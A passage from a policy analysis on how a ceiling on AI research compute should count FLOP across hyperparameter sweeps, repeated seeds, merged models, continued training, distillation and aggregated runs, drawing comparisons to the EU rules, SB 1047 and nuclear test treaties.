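The MIRI draft's phrase about hyperparameter searches best fits population-based training. This method periodically ranks the models being trained, replaces the weights of the worst with those of the best, and slightly changes the hyperparameters copied with them.

Suppose the team's 40 models train this way on 25 billion tokens each, and after every 5 billion tokens, copies of the ten strongest replace the ten weakest. The total is still 6 × 10^21 FLOP, but the 40 trials are no longer separate. The winning model may have started in trial 1, been copied into trial 30, and finished in trial 12.

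Tracing the winner's weights back to the start and counting only that compute gives a figure that is far too low. Because each copy replaces the old weights, the chain of training behind the winner is 25 billion tokens long and took 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, no more than an ordinary trial. The other 97.5 percent of the compute went into competing trials, which were needed to determine which weights to copy.

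The whole population should therefore count as one run, including the training before any weights are copied. This should hold whether a program or a researcher copies the weights, since a team could otherwise avoid the rule by copying them by hand. If the trials pass on only their settings, each still trains its own weights, so the ordinary rule for sweeps applies.

### Repeated seeds

Two runs that differ only in their seed give different results, sometimes very different ones. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) fine-tuned language models 59 times for each of 36 combinations of base model and amount of data. They call everything that determines the outcome except chance a *recipe*. One recipe trains a model to recognize false answers. Most of its runs scored about 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5, but 12 fell below the required 0.70, and several of those were little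 better than guessing. A researcher who tried this recipe once would have had a four in five chance of missing the problem.

The number of repeats a team needs depends on the claim it wants to support. If a recipe fails with probability ε, the chance that N runs all succeed is (1 − ε)^N. To claim that the failure rate is no higher than ε, with at most a probability δ of being wrong, a team that sees no failures needs

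N ≥ log δ / log (1 − ε)

N is 22 when ε and δ are both 10 percent, 59 when both are 5 percent, and 459 when both are 1 percent. Choi and colleagues recommend 22 or 59, given the cost of training.

Fewer repeats may be enough to show that one method is better than another on average. AlgoPerf runs a 20-trial search five times and takes the median of the five results, for a total of 100 trials per algorithm on each task. If every trial were as large as one in the example team's sweep, a single search would take 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is under the ceiling, but all five would take 1.5 × 10^22, which is over it.

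The same happens to the example team if the rule adds seeds together:

| Repeats | Total at 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP per run | Largest run that fits under 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^21 |
| 5 | 1.8 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^21 |
| 22 | 7.9 × 10^22 | 4.5 × 10^20 |
| 59 | 2.1 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^20 |
| 459 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^19 |

Under the ceiling, the team may run two seeds but not five, although five would give better evidence and would not produce a larger model. It could run all five by shortening each run from 200 billion tokens to 111 billion. For 22 repeats, it would have to shorten each run to about 25 billion tokens, and the result might not hold at the size the team cares about.

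This is a problem even for someone who wants to slow AI research, because researchers would still test new methods under the rule. They would just test them less carefully and believe more false results, including in safety research. Careful testing is already rare. Choi and colleagues examined the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found results from more than one training run for only three.

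Better planning somewhat reduces the number of runs needed. Another task from Pakhomov and colleagues was to find which of three optimizers performed best, at 95 percent confidence, with 49 runs available. A schedule that tested the results at three points fixed in advance could stop after 24 runs. A team that instead checks after every run and stops when it likes the answer will be wrong more often than it claims.

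### Exempting exact repeats

A rule could avoid the problem by exempting exact repeats, provided nobody combines their weights or selects among them. The five seeds would then count as one run of 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP. This exemption is sensible, but it would be easy to abuse if carelessly written.

An "exact" repeat is hard to define. In the work of Choi and colleagues, a recipe fixes the base model, the training data, the procedure and its settings, the software, and which sources of randomness may vary. The last item matters most in a legal definition, because a program can use the seed to draw the learning rate at random. Forty trials of a random search would then be 40 "repeats" that differ only in their seeds. Using the seed to select the training data is also risky, because each run could learn from a different part of a large collection. The exemption should cover only seeds that control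 the starting weights, the order of the data and similar details of a run.

The example team must also choose which of its five models to continue training. If it picks the best, the other four have helped to produce the final model. With the recipe that failed in 12 of 59 runs, a team that trained one model would get a bad one about a fifth of the time. If 12 in 59 is the true failure rate, a team that trained five and kept the best would get a bad one only about once in 3,000 attempts. Choi and colleagues found two published models whose developers had chosen the best of three seeds. To qualify for the exemption, the example team would have to name the seed it will continue before it sees any results.

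The team could also combine the weights after the inspector has accepted the runs as repeats. According to a 2026 survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually stay similar enough for a developer to average their weights directly. Models that start from different random weights, as the example team's do, are much harder to average. The exemption is therefore riskier for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, although the team could combine the models' outputs in either case.

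The simplest protection is to delete the weights of every model except the one the team named in advance, once the team has measured them all. Deletion makes it harder for other researchers to check the work, so the rule might let the team leave copies with the inspector instead. A limit on the number of repeats would also help. With a limit of 59, the most that Choi and colleagues recommend, the exempt runs could together use 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is a lot to exempt from a ceiling of 10^22. A limit of five would reduce this to 5 × 10^22 and still cover a test like AlgoPerf's.

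A clause with these protections might say:

*Up to five runs count as one run, with the compute of the largest, if they differ only in a seed that controls starting weights and data order, if the developer names before the first run the one model it will keep, and if it deletes or deposits the others after measuring them.*

### Ensembles and merged models

Developers can also deliberately combine the outputs of separately trained models, average the models' weights, or train parts separately and join them into one model.

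To combine outputs, a developer runs every model on the same input and takes the average or the most common answer. The models' mistakes partly cancel, but running five models takes five times as much compute as running one. A 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, recommends that developers treat models that have never trained together as separate, even when they operate as one system. By that standard, an ensemble of the team's five seeds counts as five models of 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP each, all below the ceiling.

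Averaging weights produces a single model of the original size, which costs no more to run than any of its sources. In a tutorial at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, the speakers described this as the core method of model merging. Each weight in the new model is

w = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where w₁ to wₙ are the corresponding weights in the source models, and the fractions a₁ to aₙ usually add up to 1.

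Merging models from a hyperparameter sweep can modestly improve accuracy. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned an image model many times with different settings and averaged the weights of some of the resulting models. The merged model was about 0.7 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, than the best single model from the sweep. Trials that a team would normally throw away can therefore become part of its final model, so an inspector should not treat a trial as discarded while its weights still exist.

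Under the European Commission's rule for combined weights, a model made by averaging the weights from the example team's five seeds would count as 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP and exceed the ceiling, even though it is no larger than a model from a single seed and may be only slightly better. The Forum's advice leaves this case unclear because it mentions only combined models that the developer then trains further.

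Developers who plan a merger from the start typically do this further training. A team could train five models of 3 billion parameters, each on a different 200 billion tokens, merge them into a model with 15 billion parameters, and use another 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train the parts to work together. The Forum and the Commission would both count all of this training, a total of 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

Such a plan in effect produces one larger model. It has more parameters than any of the separate runs and has learned from a trillion tokens, while each run used only 200 billion. An average of five seeds has neither advantage, since all five learned from the same data and the average is no bigger than any one of them. Most combinations fall between these cases. For example, an ensemble of five specialists, with a program that sends each question to the right one, has learned from all their data even though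 the specialists never trained together, and the Forum's test would miss it.

Under one possible test, the parts of any combination should count together, whether or not they were trained together, if the combination has more parameters in use than its largest part and has learned from more data. For averaged weights, it is simpler to add up the compute every time, as the Commission does. This overstates how much a merger of similar models gains, but the inspector doesn't have to measure the gain.

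Whatever the test, the rule should count shared training only once. Suppose the team trains one seed with 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, fine-tunes five copies of it with 10^21 FLOP each, and averages them. The correct total is 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is within the ceiling. Adding up the full training history of each copy would give 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, because it would count the original run five times. Averaging several checkpoints from one run adds almost nothing to the total, because that run's compute is already counted.

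### Discarded branches

The Forum also recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches of a model, on the grounds that the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. If a developer keeps several variants of one base model that exceed a threshold, the Forum recommends requiring it to report only the best of them every six months. Like the Commission's exemption for failed experiments, this advice suits laws about finished models better than a ceiling on research.

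Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) object in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that selecting among branches is part of development. Both sides have a point. Choosing one of 40 trials passes on only about five bits of information, which is tiny compared with the billions of weights in a model, but those bits may be exactly what the researchers wanted to know.

An experiment with AI agents shows how much discarded trials can contribute to later ones. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, let agents improve a small language model within tight limits on size and time. In one version, the agents could read what earlier trials had tried and how they turned out, while in another they saw only the best score so far. Over 200 trials, the agents with the record found 16 improvements and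 reduced the model's error measure by 0.73 percent. Over the same number of trials, the agents without it found three improvements, reduced the error measure by 0.33 percent, and made no progress in the last 125 trials.

This is only one comparison, and the record included successes as well as failures, but it suggests that discarded trials can influence the final result through what the agents learn from them. The Forum's advice would leave out nearly all of this work. In another of Ning and colleagues' searches, only five of 200 trials improved on the best earlier result. Training the final model took at most 12 H100-hours, while the search took up to 2,400. A ceiling on research that ignored discarded branches would miss more than 99 percent of that search's compute.

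### Searches run by AI agents

Counting only the largest trial left a smaller gap when people had to design and launch every run. Agents can now design and launch runs continuously. In the three main searches by Ning and colleagues, agents submitted 1,197 trials, and another 600 served as controls. No person chose or repaired a trial while the searches ran. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 tasks, using 324 agent runs with a budget of 100 steps each, or up to 32,400 steps in all.

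Individual trials can be very small. In one test in *AutoScientists* (2026), each experiment was a five-minute training run on one H100. At half the chip's peak speed, that is about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP, so roughly 67,000 such runs would fit under a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP even if the rule counted them all as one experiment. A hundred H100s could complete them in two and a half days.

Other agent projects use much more compute. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) follows one agent that submitted about 150 training jobs over ten weeks. In *Athanor* (2026), agents ran a four-day program to improve a model after its initial training. The table converts these projects' hardware time to FLOP, assuming every chip is an H100 running at half its peak speed. The estimates are rough, especially for the ten-week project, which used a mixture of chips.

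| Project | Trials or jobs | GPU-hours | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues, small-model task | 1,500 | At most 4,000 | 7.1 × 10^21 |
| Ning and colleagues, longer training task | 200 | At most 2,400 | 4.3 × 10^21 |
| *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* | About 150 | About 2,400 | 4.3 × 10^21 |
| *Athanor* | Not stated | 3,086 | 5.5 × 10^21 |

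Each project comes close to the example ceiling, and Ning and colleagues' two tasks together would exceed it, at 1.14 × 10^22 FLOP. Their largest single trial used about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or one five-hundredth of the limit. None of these projects would exceed a ceiling applied to each trial separately, even if they grew a hundredfold.

The totals also depend on what the rule counts as part of a trial. Half of the time limit in Ning and colleagues' small-model task was for testing the model rather than training it. Without the testing, their two tasks would total about 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP and stay under the ceiling. In *Athanor*, training used 54 percent of the available GPU-hours, evaluation 22 percent, and generating samples 17 percent. Agents use evaluation to guide the next trial, so a rule for automated searches has good reason to count evaluation.

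Finally, the rule must define when an automated search ends. A grid search ends after its last combination has run, but agents can keep proposing trials indefinitely. By default, the software used by Ning and colleagues stops after 48 hours, or after four hours without an improvement. A laboratory could restart it every two days and begin a new count each time. To prevent this, the rule could count all trials whose results are added to the same record as one search, for as long as the agents keep reading from that record.

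## Counting training that continues from an earlier checkpoint

Training often starts from already trained weights, so the rule has to specify whether the earlier training counts. The example team's continuation takes 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is within the ceiling. Adding the run that produced its starting checkpoint brings the total to 1.08 × 10^22 FLOP, which exceeds the ceiling.

The boundary between the earlier run and its continuation has little technical meaning. A full checkpoint stores the state of the training algorithm along with the weights, so a team can stop on Friday, resume on Monday and get practically the same model as if it had never stopped.

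### New compute and lineage compute

Suppose the first run starts from random weights and uses c₁ FLOP, and each later run starts from the weights that the previous run produced. The rule could count the k-th run in two ways:

New compute = cₖ

Lineage compute = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

Counting only new compute gives every run a full ceiling of its own. If the team adds eight more continuations of the same size, it will have done ten runs in sequence without breaking the rule:

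| Run | New compute | Lineage compute | Tokens so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 × 10^21 | 3.6 × 10^21 | 200 billion |
| 2 | 7.2 × 10^21 | 1.08 × 10^22 | 600 billion |
| 5 | 7.2 × 10^21 | 3.24 × 10^22 | 1.8 trillion |
| 10 | 7.2 × 10^21 | 6.84 × 10^22 | 3.8 trillion |

Ten successive runs of almost 10^22 FLOP each would bring a model's total training compute to almost 10^23 FLOP. In 100 days, 16 H100s at half their peak speed could train a model this way with nearly seven times the compute the ceiling allows.

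Counting lineage compute stops the chain at the second run. The team could continue its seed for about 355 billion tokens, but not for 400 billion. Of the seed's training, only the part before the chosen checkpoint should count. If the team had saved a copy of the seed halfway, at 100 billion tokens, and continued from there for 400 billion, the total would be 9 × 10^21 FLOP, which is within the ceiling.

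Lineage compute includes only earlier runs linked through the weights, whereas Dalrymple's recursive count also includes those linked through the data. When models are merged, each earlier run still counts only once, as Erben and colleagues also recommend.

### Experiments on models that already exist

Like the history test, full lineage counting would immediately put every experiment on an existing large model over the ceiling. A researcher fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on a single page of text would start with a count 300 times the limit. Choosing a small model doesn't help much. The model with 3.8 billion parameters in the European Commission's example took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and the Commission gives a typical figure of 10^23 FLOP even for models with one billion parameters.

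The rule would also encourage waste. The team could use 9 × 10^21 FLOP to train a new model from scratch, but could not use a millionth of that to train an existing model further, even if that might answer the same question.

This problem arises only with models that predate the rule or were trained under an exemption. Every other lawful model will have a lineage within the ceiling. Drafters can therefore count the whole lineage of a new model toward the ceiling and set a separate limit for training added to old ones.

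### Separate limits for added training

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues applies the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the main limit, to all training of models that predate the agreement. Otherwise a developer could resume training DeepSeek-V3 on general text, argue that this was still pre-training, and claim the higher limit.

The MIRI limit is low enough to stop some important work. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total. About 20 percent of that went to post-training, according to Erben and colleagues. That is roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or eight times the MIRI limit. Applying the same one-to-ten ratio to the example ceiling would leave 10^21 FLOP for added training, enough to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on about 2.4 billion tokens.

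The EU's guidelines use a fraction instead of a fixed amount. Someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Those duties cover only the modification, according to the European Commission's FAQ. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold. *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives this as a third of 10^25 FLOP for the most capable models and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. It adds that few modifications are likely to reach the limit now, though the Commission expects more will later.

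The one-third rule does not apply to a company that continues training its own model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that such training remains part of the same model's life cycle. The AI Office had earlier proposed a stricter rule in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025). Under that proposal, a developer's own modifications could create a distinct model if they used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3 × 10^24 for the duties that come with systemic risk. The example team's continuation uses more than twice the lower figure.

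California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that fine-tuning apparently would not have counted if the original model was below 10^26 operations. On that reading, a developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with 9 × 10^25 more, and stayed outside the bill.

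Pistillo and Villalobos propose that American law count fine-tuning toward a threshold only if it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate".

The table applies the four rules to the team's seed and to DeepSeek-V3:

| Rule | Limit on added training | Team's seed | DeepSeek-V3 | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 | 10^23 | Banned |
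| EU guidelines | One-third of original compute | 1.2 × 10^21 | 10^24 | The modifier has duties for the modification |
| Senate Bill 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25, for models above 10^26 | None | None | The result is a new covered model |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 15 percent of original compute | 5.4 × 10^20 | 4.5 × 10^23 | The added training counts |

Only the MIRI draft forbids anything. The other three rules determine who has legal duties, so a drafter who uses their numbers to set a ceiling is applying them for a different purpose.

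A fraction of the original compute also works poorly as a ceiling because it allows the most added training on the largest models. One-third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute is a hundred times the example ceiling. Researchers may also not know the original compute, since many developers keep it secret. A fixed amount avoids both problems, but it allows large additions relative to a small model's original training. The MIRI limit would let someone add 28 times the seed's original training.

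### The evidence for 15 percent

Pistillo and Villalobos want to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining that is presented as fine-tuning. They consider it impractical to count all fine-tuning, because it is very common and typically uses less than 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They therefore look for the smallest amount of added training that detectably improves a model's general abilities.

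Their calculation uses a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its training compute. It comes from a 2022 paper on Chinchilla, a language model made by DeepMind. In the version that Pistillo and Villalobos use, the error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. They estimate that chance alone changes the error by about 1 percent, so an improvement has to be about 2 percent to be statistically convincing. To reduce the error to 98 percent of its old value, a developer needs

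0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

times the original compute. That is an increase of 14.4 percent, which they round up to 15.

This is weak evidence for a legal limit. The scaling law describes models trained from scratch, not fine-tuning. The answer also depends heavily on how large an improvement the rule requires. A 1 percent improvement would take about 7 percent more compute, and a 3 percent improvement would take about 23 percent more. In the Chinchilla paper's formula, the exponent applies only to the part of the error that more training can remove. With that paper's figures, reducing Chinchilla's total error by 2 percent would take about three times its original compute, so 15 percent may be far too low for general abilities.

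For specific skills, 15 percent may be far too high. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge a counterexample, a fine-tuning method that can greatly improve performance on practical tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. Erben and colleagues describe two more cases, and Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which the research group wrote with staff at Google DeepMind, gives two from reasoning models:

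| Added training | Share of original compute | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning of Tülu 405B | About 0.001 percent | 58.2 to 61.2, average of many tests |
| Mathematics training of a model with 1.3 billion parameters | About 2 percent | 45 to 68 percent on school mathematics |
| Reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 | Probably under 10 percent | 48 to 77 percent on graduate-level science questions |
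| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | About 20 percent | 10 to 71 percent on a mathematics competition |

The o1 case is the least certain. OpenAI has not published the compute figure, so the share is Epoch AI's guess, and some of the improvement comes from having the model generate more reasoning before it answers. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the same compute would have produced almost no improvement if OpenAI had used it for more pre-training.

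Reinforcement learning has also made large amounts of added training normal. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training used 10 percent as much compute as pre-training, one more tenfold increase would make the two equal. Growth has to slow at about that point, because a developer would then be doubling its total training compute. Most developers do not publish how they divide compute between stages, so the current share is uncertain, but Epoch AI expected reasoning training to become the majority soon.

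The 15 percent threshold therefore no longer separates minor changes from major ones. Developers made large improvements with less than 15 percent in 2024, and reinforcement learning for leading models now probably exceeds 15 percent routinely.

### Whether the limit applies once or after each continuation

A developer who may add a certain amount of training to a model will want to know whether it can add the same amount again. With a percentage, the answer depends on what the rule compares. The table shows the lineage compute after ten continuations, each just within the limit, as a multiple of the original:

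| Comparison | Ten runs of 14 percent | Ten runs of 33 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Each run with the original model | 2.4 times | 4.3 times |
| Each run with the lineage of the model it starts from | 3.7 times | About 17 times |
| All added training with the original model | Over the limit at the second run | Over the limit at the second run |

Pistillo and Villalobos choose the last method when they write "in the aggregate". It's the only one of the three that limits the total. The Commission's FAQ refers to "the modification or fine-tuning" but does not explain how to count a series of modifications, perhaps made by different people.

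The MIRI draft applies its limit to each run. Ten successive runs of just under 10^23 FLOP each could therefore add almost 10^24 to an old model, as much as the draft allows for training a new one. Inspectors would have to approve each of these runs and could refuse after the first few. But ten runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each would need no approval and could add almost 10^23.

The limit should apply once to each old model, and the amount already used should follow the weights. Suppose the limit is 10^21 FLOP. If one researcher adds 6 × 10^20 to an old model and publishes the result, the next researcher may add only 4 × 10^20 to that version, but may still add the full 10^21 to the original. This works only if researchers can prove where a checkpoint came from. A clause might say:

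*The compute of an experiment includes all earlier training from which its starting weights descend, with each run counted once. For weights that existed before this law took effect, only later training counts, and it may not exceed 10^21 FLOP in total.*

### Fifty experiments from one checkpoint

Researchers often start many experiments from the same checkpoint. Suppose the team starts 50 from its seed, which took 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and each adds 10^20. The rule could charge the seed's compute to every experiment, charge it once to the whole group, or divide it into 50 shares:

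| Method | Count for each experiment | Count for all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge every experiment in full | 3.7 × 10^21 | 1.85 × 10^23 |
| Charge the group once | Not applicable | 8.6 × 10^21 |
| Divide into equal shares | 1.72 × 10^20 | 8.6 × 10^21 |

If each branch is a separate experiment, its total should include all of the seed's training compute, because each of the 50 models builds on all of that training. The combined figure of 1.85 × 10^23 FLOP is meaningless in that case, since it counts the seed's training 50 times and the chips ran it only once. If the 50 branches count as one experiment, for example because they form a sweep, the rule should count the seed once. The group then totals 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is within the ceiling.

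Dividing a checkpoint's compute among the experiments that continue from it works badly for a ceiling, even though the shares add up to the compute actually used. The first experiment's share would fall whenever the team started another, so nobody could know its final count in advance. A laboratory could also start trivial experiments just to reduce each one's share. If 600 experiments continued from a checkpoint that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, each one's share would be only 5 × 10^21 FLOP.

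Counting the checkpoint's full compute toward every branch also has a drawback. A checkpoint that took 9.95 × 10^21 FLOP leaves only 5 × 10^19 FLOP for each branch, so a laboratory that planned to run many experiments would have to stop training its shared checkpoint earlier. The laboratory can plan for this because it knows the checkpoint's compute before it starts any branch.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier suggest that regulators might prefer to regulate developers or whole families of models, because two models from the same base often behave alike, but they leave the details open. A family would be a very broad unit for a ceiling on experiments, since DeepSeek-V3's family would include every fine-tuned version anyone has made.

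### Teacher models and generated data

A new model can also benefit from earlier training by learning from a teacher model's outputs, without copying its weights. Suppose the team trains its 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, and a 30-billion-parameter teacher processes every token to provide next-token probabilities for the student to learn from. The teacher performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so running it takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, more than three times the compute of the student's own training. If the teacher was trained on 6 trillion tokens, that training took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

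| What counts | Total FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 3.6 × 10^21 | Allowed |
| The student's training and the teacher's answers | 1.56 × 10^22 | Forbidden |
| The student's training, the teacher's answers and the teacher's training | 1.1 × 10^24 | Forbidden |

Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers in this case, but not the compute used to train the teacher, because nobody can tell how much of a teacher's training ends up in the student. They would count the training of both models if the two train together and improve each other.

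Casper, Bailey and Schreier want the teacher's training to count as well. They call the gap left by omitting it the "distillation loophole". Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from DeepSeek-R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of training R1.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training a student model with a teacher model can reduce the compute a developer needs by up to about tenfold. They suggest either lowering the threshold by the same factor for any model trained with a teacher, or regulating every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold. Under the example ceiling, the first option would limit experiments that use a teacher to 10^21 FLOP, and the second would forbid using an existing large model as a teacher.

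The tenfold estimate combines evidence about model size with evidence about training steps. TinyBERT, a small language model, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. In another study, a program that learned by trial and error needed about a tenth as many steps when it had expert teachers. A drafter needs to know how much less compute a student needs than an equally good model trained without a teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos give one such comparison for language models, in which the best students needed 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction rather than a tenfold one.

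A ceiling should always count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, but count the compute used to train the teacher only if that training took place after the rule began. Generating the answers is part of the experiment, and an inspector can measure the compute it uses. Counting the training of older teachers would put every student of an existing large model over the ceiling. If the training of newer teachers were also left out, a laboratory could train one model up to the limit, use it to teach a second, and use the second to teach a third.

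Generated training data needs similar treatment. Epoch AI estimates that generating data for phi-4, a Microsoft language model, took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, though it considers this an extreme case. Developers now generate more than text. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used models to create practice environments with tools, tasks and grading rules.

If a ceiling on experiments excluded the compute used to generate reusable data, as Erben and colleagues do, the team could move much of its computation into preparing a dataset. A reusable dataset is like a checkpoint from which many experiments start, so the same rule can apply. The full compute used to generate the data counts toward each experiment that uses it, and counts once toward a group of experiments that are counted together.

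If the team buys its data or answers from another company, it may not know how much compute was used to produce them. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would let developers estimate the amount from the context and the market price of compute, and would require them to explain the estimate in an itemized report.

### Enlarged models

A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters and training further. The larger model learns faster than one that starts from random weights, because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos found reports of savings from 20 to 76 percent, depending on the method. The highest figure comes from an image model. One method saved 22.5 percent for GPT-2 Medium, a language model from 2019.

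They would lower the threshold to match. The American threshold of 10^26 operations would fall to 5 × 10^25 for enlarged models, or to 2 × 10^25 under their most cautious estimate. The same adjustment would reduce the example ceiling to 5 × 10^21 or 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

Lineage compute already covers part of this problem, because it adds the small model's training to the training of the enlarged one. It doesn't count the compute that enlarging a model saves, and probably shouldn't. Better training algorithms and cleaner data also save compute, and a drafter who lowered the ceiling for one efficient method would have to do the same for all. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings. Drafters can deal with efficiency more simply by lowering the ceiling for every experiment from time to time.

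Developers can also build a larger model from several trained ones. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. They would count only the largest, for a total of 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. They acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, but had seen no evidence of anyone doing so. Under a ceiling on experiments, the compute used to train every part should count, as in other planned mergers.

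### Openly available models

Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose not counting the compute behind any model or dataset that was already openly available and that the developer obtained for free. They argue that records of how open models and datasets were made are often inconsistent, so a developer may be unable to calculate the compute behind them. They add that anyone can use these resources without effort, so counting their compute would not prevent anyone from gaining their capabilities.

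The exemption would make a ceiling easy to get around. The example team could publish its seed, download it again, and continue training with the count restarted at zero. Casper, Bailey and Schreier therefore suggest an exception for a developer's own recent releases, such as those from the six months before work on the new model begins. The team's continuation would then count as 1.08 × 10^22 FLOP if it started within six months of publication, and as 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP if it started later.

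A six-month waiting period would add nine waits to the chain of ten runs, which would then take more than four and a half years instead of 100 days. But two laboratories could avoid the wait by taking turns, each continuing from the other's latest release. Casper, Bailey and Schreier define a developer to include organizations in a formal partnership. This would cover laboratories that had signed an agreement, but not those that cooperate informally or build on each other's published work, as AI researchers often do.

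A fixed date closes this gap by exempting only models released before the rule took effect. The lineage compute of any later model then counts toward an experiment that continues training it, regardless of who trained the model or whether its weights are public. Developers who publish weights would have to publish that figure too. A fixed date also removes an incentive created by a six-month exemption, which would reward laboratories for releasing models they might otherwise have kept private for safety reasons.

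## Adding up runs that were divided into smaller pieces

Lineage compute adds up runs that pass weights from one to the next, but one piece of work can also consist of several runs that share no weights. The example team's sweep and its five seeds share researchers, a budget and a purpose. If several companies divided those runs among themselves, each company's records would show only a few modest experiments.

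Inspectors use an aggregation rule to decide when to add smaller runs together, whatever job names, accounts or companies they appear under. Most work is divided for innocent reasons. Teams have separate budgets, clusters stop long jobs, and universities in different countries collaborate. The rule has to handle these cases as well as deliberate evasion.

### Four links between runs

An inspector can look for four kinds of connection:

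| Link | Catches | Misses | Wrongly joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights or results | Work that one company starts and another finishes | Parallel runs that exchange nothing until a person compares them | Any study that builds on a published paper, if published results count |
| Common control | One owner's work spread over several subsidiaries | Partners with different owners | Unrelated projects in a large company |
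| Common plan | Contractors and partners working toward one result | Plans that nobody wrote down | Independent studies listed in one long-term program |
| Closeness in time | Batches of runs that start together | Work spread over many months | Unrelated runs that happen to coincide |

None of these is enough alone. If common control were enough, the ceiling would limit the whole organization, because all of a company's runs have the same owner. A rule that required all four would be too weak, since runs would count separately whenever one link was missing. A better rule requires one link between the people responsible and another between the runs. Lawmakers have dealt with similar problems in nuclear testing, banking and air pollution.

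### Distance and time

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, not to test weapons above 150 kilotons. They then had to define one test. Under a 1990 protocol, several explosions count as one test if they occur inside a circle two kilometers in diameter and within a total of 0.1 second. The test's yield is the sum of the explosions' yields.

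Two 100-kiloton explosions one kilometer apart and 0.05 seconds apart therefore count as a single 200-kiloton test, which the treaty forbids. If they are one second apart, they count as two lawful tests, but the two countries must first agree on how to verify them because each exceeds 35 kilotons and they are less than two seconds apart.

The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) has a looser definition. Explosions form a group if each follows the last within five seconds and straight lines of at most 40 kilometers each can connect all the sites. Each explosion may have a yield of up to 150 kilotons. The group's total yield may exceed 150 kilotons only if the other country can identify and measure every explosion in it, and may never exceed 1.5 megatons.

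The 1990 protocol sets fixed limits for the whole test, while the 1976 treaty links each explosion to its neighbors. Under the 1976 definition, ten explosions spread over 45 seconds and 360 kilometers could still be one group. If a compute rule linked runs this way, an experiment could continue indefinitely, because a laboratory that started a new run every week would never leave a gap long enough to end it. Drafters who use time to link runs should either set a fixed time window or also require some other connection.

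Neither definition depends on motive. Even which of the two treaties applies depends on location. An underground nuclear explosion counts as a weapon test if it happens at a declared test site and as peaceful if it happens anywhere else. A compute rule could similarly cover every run in a declared data center, whatever its purpose.

The separate limit for groups is also worth copying. A ceiling could allow 10^22 FLOP for each run and 10^23 FLOP for a group of runs, provided the developer records every run separately. This would suit sweeps and repeated seeds, but not runs that together produce one larger model.

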